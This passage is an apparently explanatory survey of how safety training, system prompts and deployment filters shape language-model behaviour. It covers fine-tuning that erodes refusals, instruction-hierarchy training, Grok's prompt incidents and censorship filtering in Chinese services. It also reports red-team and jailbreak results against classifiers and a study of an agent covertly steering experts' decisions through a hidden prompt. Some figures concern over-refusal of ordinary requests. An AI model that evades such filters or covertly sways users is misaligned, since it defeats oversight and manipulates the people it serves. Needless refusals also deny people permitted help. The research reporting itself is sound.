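As one remedy, Qi and colleagues trained models on the missing examples, responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This changed the probabilities deeper into the response and often made the models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages instead. Between positions 20 and 100, this suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did, and the models resisted harmful openings better.

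*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers evidence that models still recognise harm at points in a response where they no longer refuse. Partway through a harmful response, researchers insert the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A probe at those tokens clearly detects the harm, and the signal strengthens as the response gets longer. The signal is much weaker at the response's ordinary tokens. So the model still represents the harm as it writes, but shallow training hasn't taught it to act on that information so late in a response.

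### When later training erodes refusals

Many companies fine-tune a safety-trained model for their own purposes, and this can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using 10,000 examples from either of two common instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. In one test, the share of requests to which Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers rose from 11% to 62% after training on Alpaca and to 81% after Dolly. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 13% to only 24% after Alpaca, but to 79% after Dolly, so the effect depends on both the model and the data.

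Zhang and colleagues studied why Llama 3 8B answered harmful requests more readily after fine-tuning. The model's activations for harmful and harmless requests were still easy to tell apart, but harmful requests had shifted along a compliance direction, which runs from refusals towards harmful answers. The fine-tuned model seemed to recognise harm as before but had become more willing to answer. This fits the view that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, although these measurements alone are correlational.

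They also scored each training example by how far it would move the model towards compliance. After fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples from Dolly, Llama 3 8B answered 37% of the harmful requests. With the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples instead, it answered 2%, fewer than before fine-tuning. This makes it more plausible that the shift towards compliance causes the loss of refusals. Low-scoring examples tended to be classification tasks or short answers based on a supplied text, while high-scoring ones were more often open questions with long answers. The label "harmless" does not quite fit every example, since one high-scoring Dolly example helps a child fake an illness to miss school.

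In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found much less erosion of safety training in models that use tools. Most of the test tasks were legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of medicine without giving the amount. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record. After safety training with DPO, it asked the user to confirm the dose.

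Plaut trained four models for safety (S), for helpfulness (H), or for one and then the other. If each term below is the safety score after the training in brackets, the share of the safety gain that survived helpfulness training is

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety}(S, \text{then } H) - \text{safety}(H)}{\text{safety}(S) - \text{safety}(H)}$$

This averaged 84% at both tilt strengths tested. In the reverse order, only 4 to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived safety training. Across all the training runs, models that gained more safety tended to lose more helpfulness.

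Several differences could explain why safety lasted here but not in the *DataShield* experiments. Zhang and colleagues measured refusals of harmful requests, while Plaut mostly measured caution with legitimate ones. A cautious agent can also be helpful, and Plaut suggests that safety training may leave a model close to a good solution for helpfulness too. Tool use is a less likely explanation, because Plaut cites earlier studies in which further training did erode safety in agents. Those studies defined safety as refusing harmful requests, as Zhang and colleagues did.

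The training method may also matter. Every ordinary SFT example shows the model complying, so each one can push it towards compliance. In DPO, whatever the two responses share largely cancels out, so a pair in which both attempt the task teaches the model little about whether to attempt it. Helpfulness scores in Plaut's data were also almost unrelated to safety scores, so preferring the more helpful response did not systematically favour the riskier one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because safety training used the same method and did erase most of the helpfulness gain.

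Plaut has not ruled out the possibility that the helpfulness training was ineffective. A more direct comparison would start from one safety-trained model and use the same helpful responses to train one copy with SFT and another with DPO. Testing both copies for refusals of harmful requests and for caution with legitimate ones would show whether the difference comes from the training method or the kind of safety tested.

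## How does a system prompt change what a trained model does?

Unlike safety training, a system prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins is one example. A system prompt works because the model can draw on earlier text as it writes, and because post-training has taught it to follow instructions placed there. Models vary widely in how reliably they follow the system prompt when the user asks for something that conflicts with it.

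### How later tokens use the prompt

As a model processes a system prompt, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key k and a value v. For a later token i, the layer computes a third list, the query q, and compares it with the keys of all the tokens so far. Token j then receives this share of the attention:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}$$

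Here d is the length of the lists. The layer takes an average of the stored values, weighted by these shares, and uses it to update the activations of token i. Real models make many such comparisons in parallel in each layer. If the system prompt includes an instruction to answer in French, the values stored for those words can push every position in the response towards French.

The model processes each token without access to later ones, so the keys and values of a system prompt at the start of the context are the same whatever the user writes. The user's message can only change how strongly later tokens attend to them. Loos and Eberle showed in cache-swapping experiments that these stored keys and values alone can change a model's behaviour.

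Attention gives the model access to the instructions in a system prompt, but post-training makes the model likely to follow them. A base model might treat "Answer in French" as part of a document and continue it with more instructions. Post-training uses examples in which the system prompt has its own place in the chat template and is followed by responses that comply with it. Training on these examples makes such responses more likely.

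The attention formula also gives a reason why instructions might lose influence in a long conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that a system prompt has 200 tokens, and each scores 2 points higher in the exponent than an ordinary conversation token. Each prompt token then has e², or 7.4, times the weight of an ordinary one. The prompt receives 60% of the attention after 1,000 tokens of conversation, 13% after 10,000, and only 1.5% after 100,000. With an advantage of 6 points, it would still receive 45% after 100,000 tokens. Instructions should therefore lose less influence the better training has taught the model to pick out the system prompt in long contexts.

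The model's own earlier responses matter too. If it has slipped out of a persona once, the slip becomes part of the text it is continuing. Both arguments are reasons to expect fading, but they don't show how common it is. The experiments described below can't show this either, because they mostly used a single question and answer.

### How much of the network a prompt changes

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much different system prompts change a model's activations. They gave 100 general questions to 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, once without a system prompt and once with each of 20 system prompts.

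Usama and Chang compared the activations at each layer using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is close to 1 if tokens with similar activations stay similar when the prompt is added, and dissimilar ones stay dissimilar. Rotating all the activations together or scaling them by the same factor does not change CKA. A layer counted as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95. The table shows the average share of layers changed in the 14 models with up to 14 billion weights.

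| Kind of system prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Be a grumpy old man who hates technology | 50.3% |
| Format | Use only bullet points | 44.5% |
| Subject | Be a chef trained in French cuisine | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests related to violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | Be a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

Persona and safety prompts differed just as markedly in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, at 81.5% and 9.1% respectively. Among the persona prompts, those furthest from a model's usual manner tended to change the most layers. The Shakespearean actor prompt changed 61% of layers, and the kindergarten teacher prompt changed 36%.

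Usama and Chang linked these changes to behaviour. For ten coding requests, they patched activations from runs without a system prompt into runs with one. In 16 of the 17 models, patching the five layers that changed most altered the amount of code in the output more than patching the five that changed least. Models whose layers changed more also varied their wording more across the 20 prompts (rank correlation 0.761).

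Probes could identify the kind of prompt at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Usama and Chang conclude that models represent safety instructions but act on them only superficially, and that this explains why jailbreaks overcome the instructions so easily.

The main problem with this conclusion is the choice of questions. They covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, and Usama and Chang don't describe any harmful ones. An instruction to use bullet points applies to every answer, but an instruction to refuse requests about hacking wouldn't affect an answer about history, so a model that followed both perfectly would show much the same contrast. The 7.3% may largely reflect how seldom the safety instructions applied. Repeating the measurement with harmful requests, and counting refusals with and without the safety prompt, would test this.

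The evidence about behaviour doesn't show whether the kinds of prompt that change fewer layers also affect behaviour less. The correlation of 0.761 compares models rather than kinds of prompt, and the patching experiment covered only code.

CKA can also miss a small change that matters. If X holds the original activations, with each column centred on zero, and E is the change that the prompt makes, Usama and Chang show that for small changes

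$$1 - \mathrm{CKA} \lesssim \frac{2 \lVert E \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert}$$

The drop in CKA is roughly proportional to the square of the change in a layer's activations. If a persona prompt lowers a layer's CKA to 0.92, the layer counts as changed. A prompt that moved the activations in the same pattern but half as far would lower CKA to only about 0.98, and the layer would not count. Arditi and colleagues found that refusals can depend on very few directions in the activations, so a safety prompt might work well without changing much else.

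A prompt telling the model that it had no restrictions changed nearly the same layers by nearly the same amounts as the safety prompts (an average correlation of 0.997). Usama and Chang take this as evidence that both kinds of instruction use the same pathway. But CKA measures the size of a change and not its direction, so pushing a model towards refusal or away from it could look identical. Both kinds of instruction also have little bearing on how a model should answer harmless questions.

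### Training a model to rank instructions

A system prompt is often compatible with a user's request, but the two can conflict. In one example from *HIPO* (2026), a user wants advice about electric cars, and the system prompt only requires the model to offer options and explain them. In another, the user asks for a fact, but the system prompt forbids direct answers and tells the model to reply with questions. The model can't follow both instructions, so it needs a rule for choosing between them.

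Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed training models to give some instructions priority over others. The system message came first, then the user's messages, then text returned by tools such as search engines. They compared language models with an operating system that lets any program run with full privileges. Computers became safer when they distinguished between levels of access, and the researchers wanted models to do the same with instructions. They generated examples of conflicting instructions and trained GPT-3.5 on them with SFT and RLHF. OpenAI later added the application developer between the system message and the user.

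OpenAI described a more recent version of this training in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule in terms of sets. Let B₀ contain every possible response, and let Cᵢ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, starting with the most privileged. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

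Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model can and should follow both instructions. If the user asks for the PIN, it can't follow both, so it should follow the system message.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on tasks with a simple privileged instruction, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a password secret. The tasks had to be easy so that a failure would show that the model had followed the wrong instruction, not that it couldn't do the task. A second model wrote messages that conflicted with the privileged instruction. It tested each message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it based on the result, so the attacks became harder as training went on. A short Python program graded each response, because a language model judge is easier to fool.

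A model could have earned a high reward on many of these tasks by refusing whenever a password came up. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues added tasks in which the password was not confidential and a refusal counted as failure. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses a similar problem at a lower level of the hierarchy. It adds harmless supplied text to 70% of the preference examples in which such text is not the source of the conflict, so that the model doesn't learn to treat all supplied text as an attack. Murray and colleagues used a similar remedy for Tülu 3's unwanted denials.

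After training, GPT-5-Mini correctly resolved 95% of conflicts between system and user instructions, up from 84%. Its success rate against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 64% to 88%. For conflicts between system and developer instructions, the rate stayed at 86%. Its user preference score fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40.

The same training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt contained a safety policy. Guo and colleagues changed the training and not the prompt, so the figures don't show how much the policy contributes by itself. But they count against Usama and Chang's view that safety prompts inherently provide weak control, because training can evidently make a model follow a safety policy much more closely.

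Such training may teach a model something cruder than the rule. Balp-Straffon and colleagues cite evidence that models often learn superficial shortcuts instead of a real distinction between roles. Usama and Chang cite work showing that an instruction's effect depends on its position in the context. Training on more varied conflicts should make shortcuts less useful, and *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that simulating diverse conflicts helps.

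### When the system prompt and the user disagree

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. Each model received 114,800 prompts, covering 50 tasks and 25 combinations of wording, plus control conditions. Software checked which instruction each response had followed.

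When there was no conflict, every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time. When there was a conflict, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96% for the most compliant model. Since all the models could carry out the instructions, the differences come from how they handle conflicts.

A model might follow the system prompt simply because it prefers that instruction, or because of the order in which the two appear. To allow for this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in the user's message, and defined the system authority delta (SAD) as a difference between two rates:

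$$\mathrm{SAD} = p(\text{follows } s \mid s \text{ in system prompt}) - p(\text{follows } s \mid \text{both in user's message})$$

Here s is one of the two conflicting instructions. A positive value means that moving s into the system prompt gives it extra authority.

SAD was +0.45 for Gemma 4 31B, +0.20 for gpt-oss-20b and +0.19 for the small Gemma 4 E4B. It was about zero for Gemma 3 27B and for the smallest Gemma 4 model. Qwen2.5 7B scored −0.15 and two Llama models scored −0.26 and −0.29, so an instruction influenced these three models less when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

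Gemma 3 27B's chat template has no separate system role and merges the system prompt into the user's turn, which would explain why the model gives the prompt no special authority. This supports the idea that a system prompt's authority comes from the template and the training that goes with it, although Gemma differs from models with a system role in many other ways.

Wording had the most effect where training had not settled the model's behaviour. When the user's message was phrased as a jailbreak, the two Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time, but the three models with a clearly positive SAD did not show a similar drop. A more authoritative system prompt raised compliance by 27 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b and had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Rewording a system prompt therefore strengthens it only if the model has learned to respond to such wording.

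### Predicting the winner and changing it

Llama 3.1 8B nearly always followed the user's instruction when it conflicted with the system prompt, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues checked whether the model represented which instruction it would follow. They trained probes on its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The best probe predicted the outcome with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two possible outcomes.

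Much of that accuracy can be reached without the activations, because some conflicts nearly always go the same way. A classifier given only the conflict, the wording and which instruction was in the system prompt reached 80%. The 17-point gap suggests that the activations carry information about the outcome beyond these surface features.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to change the outcome by steering. They trained a separate probe for each of four conflicts and averaged the four directions. Adding this average at layer 12 raised compliance with the system prompt from 0.132 to 0.530, excluding garbled responses. The exclusion mattered because under another setting 98% of the output consisted of repetition loops, and the software had scored some of these as compliance.

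The probe that best separated the two outcomes on these four conflicts was almost useless for steering. Adding its direction raised compliance only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. A likely reason is that this kind of probe divides the difference between the two groups' average activations by the variance along each dimension. Suppose the groups differ by 2.0 along one dimension, where the variance is 4, and by 0.2 along another, where the variance is 0.01. The weights are then 2.0/4 = 0.5 and 0.2/0.01 = 20, so the probe's direction lies almost entirely along the second dimension, even though the groups differ ten times as much along the first. Steering with it would mainly push the activations where they hardly vary, which could easily disrupt the text without changing the decision.

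Huang and Chang found a similar gap between prediction and control in their vision model. One direction in the model predicted the outcome well but barely influenced it, while another did influence it.

Even the successful direction never worked in two of the eight arrangements of the four conflicts, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered only one model. All 41 conflicts concerned language, form, style or simple content, chosen because software could check them. The network may process conflicts over safety differently.

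### Two failures of Grok's prompt

Elon Musk's company xAI has at least twice blamed a sudden change in the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok, on the chatbot's instructions. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about other things. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions questions about a picture of a dog and a baseball player's performance.

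According to an xAI statement quoted by IT-Online, someone modified Grok's prompt without authorisation on 14 May, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its system prompts and monitor Grok around the clock. The company didn't identify the person responsible.

*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes Grok's description of the instruction but warns that the model is not a reliable source. According to that description, the prompt told Grok to include the claim "even if the query is unrelated". Such an instruction would explain the off-topic replies, but a model can make up a plausible prompt.

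In the second incident, on 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a code update the previous night had added outdated instructions to Grok's context. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

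xAI's engineers looked for the lines responsible through ablations, which means removing parts of something to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces their findings. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values in some cases, and to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread.

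This shows a limit of the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's. But here the developer told Grok to take its tone from users. The hierarchy doesn't resolve conflicts between two lines of the same prompt, such as one about core values and one about being engaging.

An ablation is a controlled experiment, so xAI's evidence is of a better kind than a before-and-after comparison. However, in its statement xAI did not say how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. PolitiFact reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public system prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That change is another possible cause. The misbehaviour started soon after the later code update, which fits xAI's account, but the two sets of instructions may have worked together. On 9 July xAI also replaced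 Grok 3 with Grok 4, so Grok's later behaviour doesn't show what effect removing the lines had.

Even if the prompt caused the behaviour, the effect also depended on the model, because another model might have treated the same three lines as a request for blunt humour.

xAI may have controlled Grok through more than its system prompt. In 2025, the company removed instructions that protected Elon Musk and Donald Trump from being named as sources of misinformation. The Decoder found that Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer afterwards, although xAI said it had not changed the prompt again. Further fine-tuning could explain this, and publishing the system prompt would not reveal that training.

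### A hidden lean in the system prompt

A system prompt can also influence people's decisions through advice that looks reasonable. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 people experienced in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or discontinue an advisory programme.

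Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists the task's four analytical decisions and final recommendation, each with two defensible options. One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a hidden system prompt gave the agent this lean but required it to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

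Participants chose the option the agent favoured in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no effect. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so the participants' own views and the model's usual preferences can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that a few lines of hidden text changed what people decided. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

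The lean on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the coin flips for the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. It suggests that a prompt can influence a conclusion mainly through the steps that lead to it.

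Few participants showed awareness of this influence. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. In *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, Wright (2026) reports that six guessed the study was about AI's influence on decisions, and none suspected the coin flips. The agent made a good case for one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other, but it didn't deceive anyone about the data.

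The effect may be smaller in practice. The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and their recommendation had no real consequences. The task was also designed so that both options were defensible, which means deferring to the agent was not a mistake. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, expects people to be harder to influence when a task matters more to them. She also points out that an organisation could influence its staff this way on purpose, by writing its values into the system prompt of every agent they work with.

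The agent would not have been neutral even without the hidden instruction. According to KIberblick, an agent with no assigned lean picked the same five options in 91% of test runs.

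## What do filters around a deployed model do?

A deployment filter acts on the request or the response from outside the model, and can stop a harmful answer that the model would otherwise have given. Unlike a system prompt, it does not change the probabilities of the model's responses. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones.

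### The path of a request

A request can go through up to three checks. An input check reads the user's message first, and can reject it or send it to another model. While the model writes, a monitor can read its activations and pause the response for further checking. An output check reads the response, and can cut it off or replace it with a stock message.

Products combine these checks in different ways. On ChatGPT's website, a separate moderation model appears to screen both the prompt and the response, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to Claude Fable 5 and recommends that business customers send blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A filter can also block an answer after the user has read part of it.

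Let b(x, y) be 1 if the filters block response y to request x, and 0 if they don't. The user then sees y with probability

$$p_{\text{seen}}(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\big(1 - b(x, y)\big)$$

and sees a notice the rest of the time. If the operator switches the filter off, the original behaviour returns at once.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Most filters give each request or response a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless requests.

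Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests and about 4,000 harmless ones. If π is the harmful share of requests, t the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, the proportion of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.004} \approx 2\%$$

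For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.01% of harmless requests, some 42 times fewer.

A second, more careful stage makes this easier. Suppose it examines only the flagged requests, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. Since the first stage no longer refuses requests itself, the developer can also set it to flag more of them, so that it catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones.

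| Filter (invented figures, per million requests) | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 95 | 4,000 | 2% |
| Same first stage, then a second | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| Looser first stage, then a second | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |

The second stage uses little compute overall because it processes only about 5% of the traffic, even with the looser first stage. The calculation assumes that the second stage is no more likely to misclassify requests that the first stage misclassified than other requests. If both stages make the same mistakes, the second adds little.

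### From a written policy to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic starts with a constitution, here a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explanations of school chemistry, for example, and forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals.

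A language model without safety training then writes requests and responses for each category. Other steps translate and paraphrase them and turn them into jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues fine-tune smaller or equal-sized language models on the results, one to judge requests and another to judge responses. The permitted categories help limit false alarms, much as harmless examples containing alarming words do in refusal training. When the policy changes, developers can edit the list of categories and generate new data without retraining the main model.

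The output classifier estimates at every token how likely the full response is to be harmful, and the software stops the response once the estimate passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues report results for two systems, which are easy to confuse. They paid outsiders to attack a prototype, and about 183 people took an active part, for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that extracts detailed answers to most questions in a domain. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would make it useless as a product. (One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response.)

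The later, practical version increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Adding the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% with safety training alone to less than 5%. Those attacks were automated, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks by determined people.

### Reading the model's activations

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers, because some responses look harmless without the request. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the request. This used 50% more compute, so they added a lightweight first stage, and later used a probe on the main model's activations for that stage. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute.

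Training a probe to judge unfinished responses is awkward, because each label describes a whole exchange. Two responses may share a harmless opening although only one becomes harmful later, and an ordinary loss would push the probe towards 50% on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position t by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

where z_t is the probe's harm score, averaged over the last 16 tokens. Positions that look harmless then count for little, while a confident false alarm carries a heavy penalty.

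In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the language model. This combination worked better than either part alone. It helps explain this result that the probe's scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. A probe can be used for monitoring even though it shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

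| System | Computing overhead (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newer design clearly saves a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement in refusals is smaller than that comparison suggests.

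The evidence that the filters protect the model is encouraging but limited. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four. No one in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage system without a probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

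On real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a closer check. Per million requests, that is about 55,000 closer checks, and the system refused 500 requests. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught them all, the other 400 refusals would be mistakes.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6. According to the security company NeuralTrust, classifiers on the model's activations can pause a response while a separate check decides whether to block or resume it. A fast classifier also checks every conversation for biological and cybersecurity topics, and a slower reasoning model examines what it flags. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a type of AI processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, though this figure does not measure how much protection the filters provide.

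SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, without such filters, one version of the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous biological information.

### Separating filters from weights in DeepSeek-R1

When a service suppresses an answer, comparing it with the same model run elsewhere can show how much the filters contribute. Let w be the share of answers that the weights suppress on their own, and f the share of the remaining answers that the filters suppress. The hosted service then suppresses

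$$s = w + (1 - w) f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{s - w}{1 - w}$$

In a hypothetical case where the downloaded weights suppress 60% of answers and the service suppresses 90%, the filters suppress 75% of the answers the weights would have given. This comparison works only if both tests use the same weights, questions, language and settings.

DeepSeek-R1 is a good case for studying these filters because its weights are public. Users can sometimes see the filter working. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, asked the service about Tiananmen Square. It typed out information about the massacre, then deleted it and suggested another subject, so the model had evidently produced the answer.

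A small version of R1 on Meyer's laptop answered the same question, but this does not show that filters account for all of the suppression, because the small version is a different model, trained to imitate R1. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 itself suppressed, and found that six such imitations suppressed at most 0.3% of them.

R1's own weights suppress many answers. On those prompts, 97.3% of its responses were stock statements favourable to China and the rest were plain refusals, all without the model's usual written reasoning. Naseh and colleagues had chosen the prompts because R1 suppressed its answers to them, so they also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 suppressed more than 90% of its answers on 86 of those topics.

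Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) reached a different result in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*. They put 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects to several models and measured how far each model's answers differed from the others'. R1 stood out on DeepSeek's own service but not on Amazon's cloud. The two deployments were nearly indistinguishable on American politics. This suggests that DeepSeek adds something in its service.

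The two results are hard to reconcile fully. Selection explains the extreme figures on the 10,030 prompts, but not those on the new questions. The studies also measured different things, and Amazon may run the weights with different settings. Asking both versions both sets of questions, and scoring the answers the same way, would help to show how much of the suppression comes from the weights.

Network traffic offers more direct evidence of filtering. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) recorded what five Chinese services sent to the user's browser. They asked each of 80 questions five times in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. DeepSeek's service, which was then running a different model, V3, sent explicit content-filter signals from its servers, sometimes after nearly the whole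 answer had reached the browser.

Input blocks were almost perfectly consistent, but of the 349 questions that triggered an output block, only 29 did so all five times. This is expected because an input filter checks the same question each time, while an output filter checks a newly sampled answer. For example, "Who is the leader of China?" could pass DeepSeek's input filter, only for the answer to be blocked because it named Xi Jinping.

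Unlike suppression by a filter, suppression trained into a model's weights can also spread to other topics. When Naseh and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 suppressed answers about Taiwan, it suppressed 95.5% of answers to new Taiwan questions. It also began suppressing answers on other Chinese subjects, and sometimes skipped its reasoning on science questions.

### Uneven effects across languages and topics

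In the tests by Ablove and colleagues, Qwen's filters blocked 20% of the questions at least once in English and 30% in simplified Chinese. DeepSeek's blocked 35% and 38%. The languages differed more than these totals suggest. At the input stage, Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. In English, Qwen blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty that it usually answered in Chinese.

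Suppression that comes from the weights can also vary by language. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, R1 suppressed 99.6% of the answers in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The English rate is 100% by construction, so it can't be compared with the others.

Counting refusals alone can miss such differences. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models and found that 23% of their political answers in Chinese were deflections, such as advice to use official channels, compared with 2% in English. An answer that says little is harder to detect than a filter that replaces the answer with an error message.

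Topic matters at least as much. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to be cautious about biology and cybersecurity, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless work. The filters diverted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to company data in Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*, but that average is a poor guide for a biologist. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

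## Do image generators respond to these choices in the same way?

Developers can put filters around an image generator, as they can around a chatbot. They also filter its training data, train it on people's preferences and alter its prompts. Many of the effects resemble those in language models. Two other techniques are much more common for images: guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt shapes the picture, and editing the weights to remove a single concept.

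### From noise to picture

Most image generators that researchers have studied are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise. At each of perhaps 50 steps, the network predicts the noise, given the user's prompt, and the software removes some of it. Different starting noise leads to different pictures, so a prompt defines a distribution over pictures, much as a prompt to a language model defines a distribution over responses.

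Some newer systems generate images the way a language model generates text, producing a picture as a series of visual tokens. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) deals with models of this kind. Developers can train them with the same objective as a chatbot, a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Other systems still use diffusion but have a language model interpret the prompt first.

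### Filtering the training pictures

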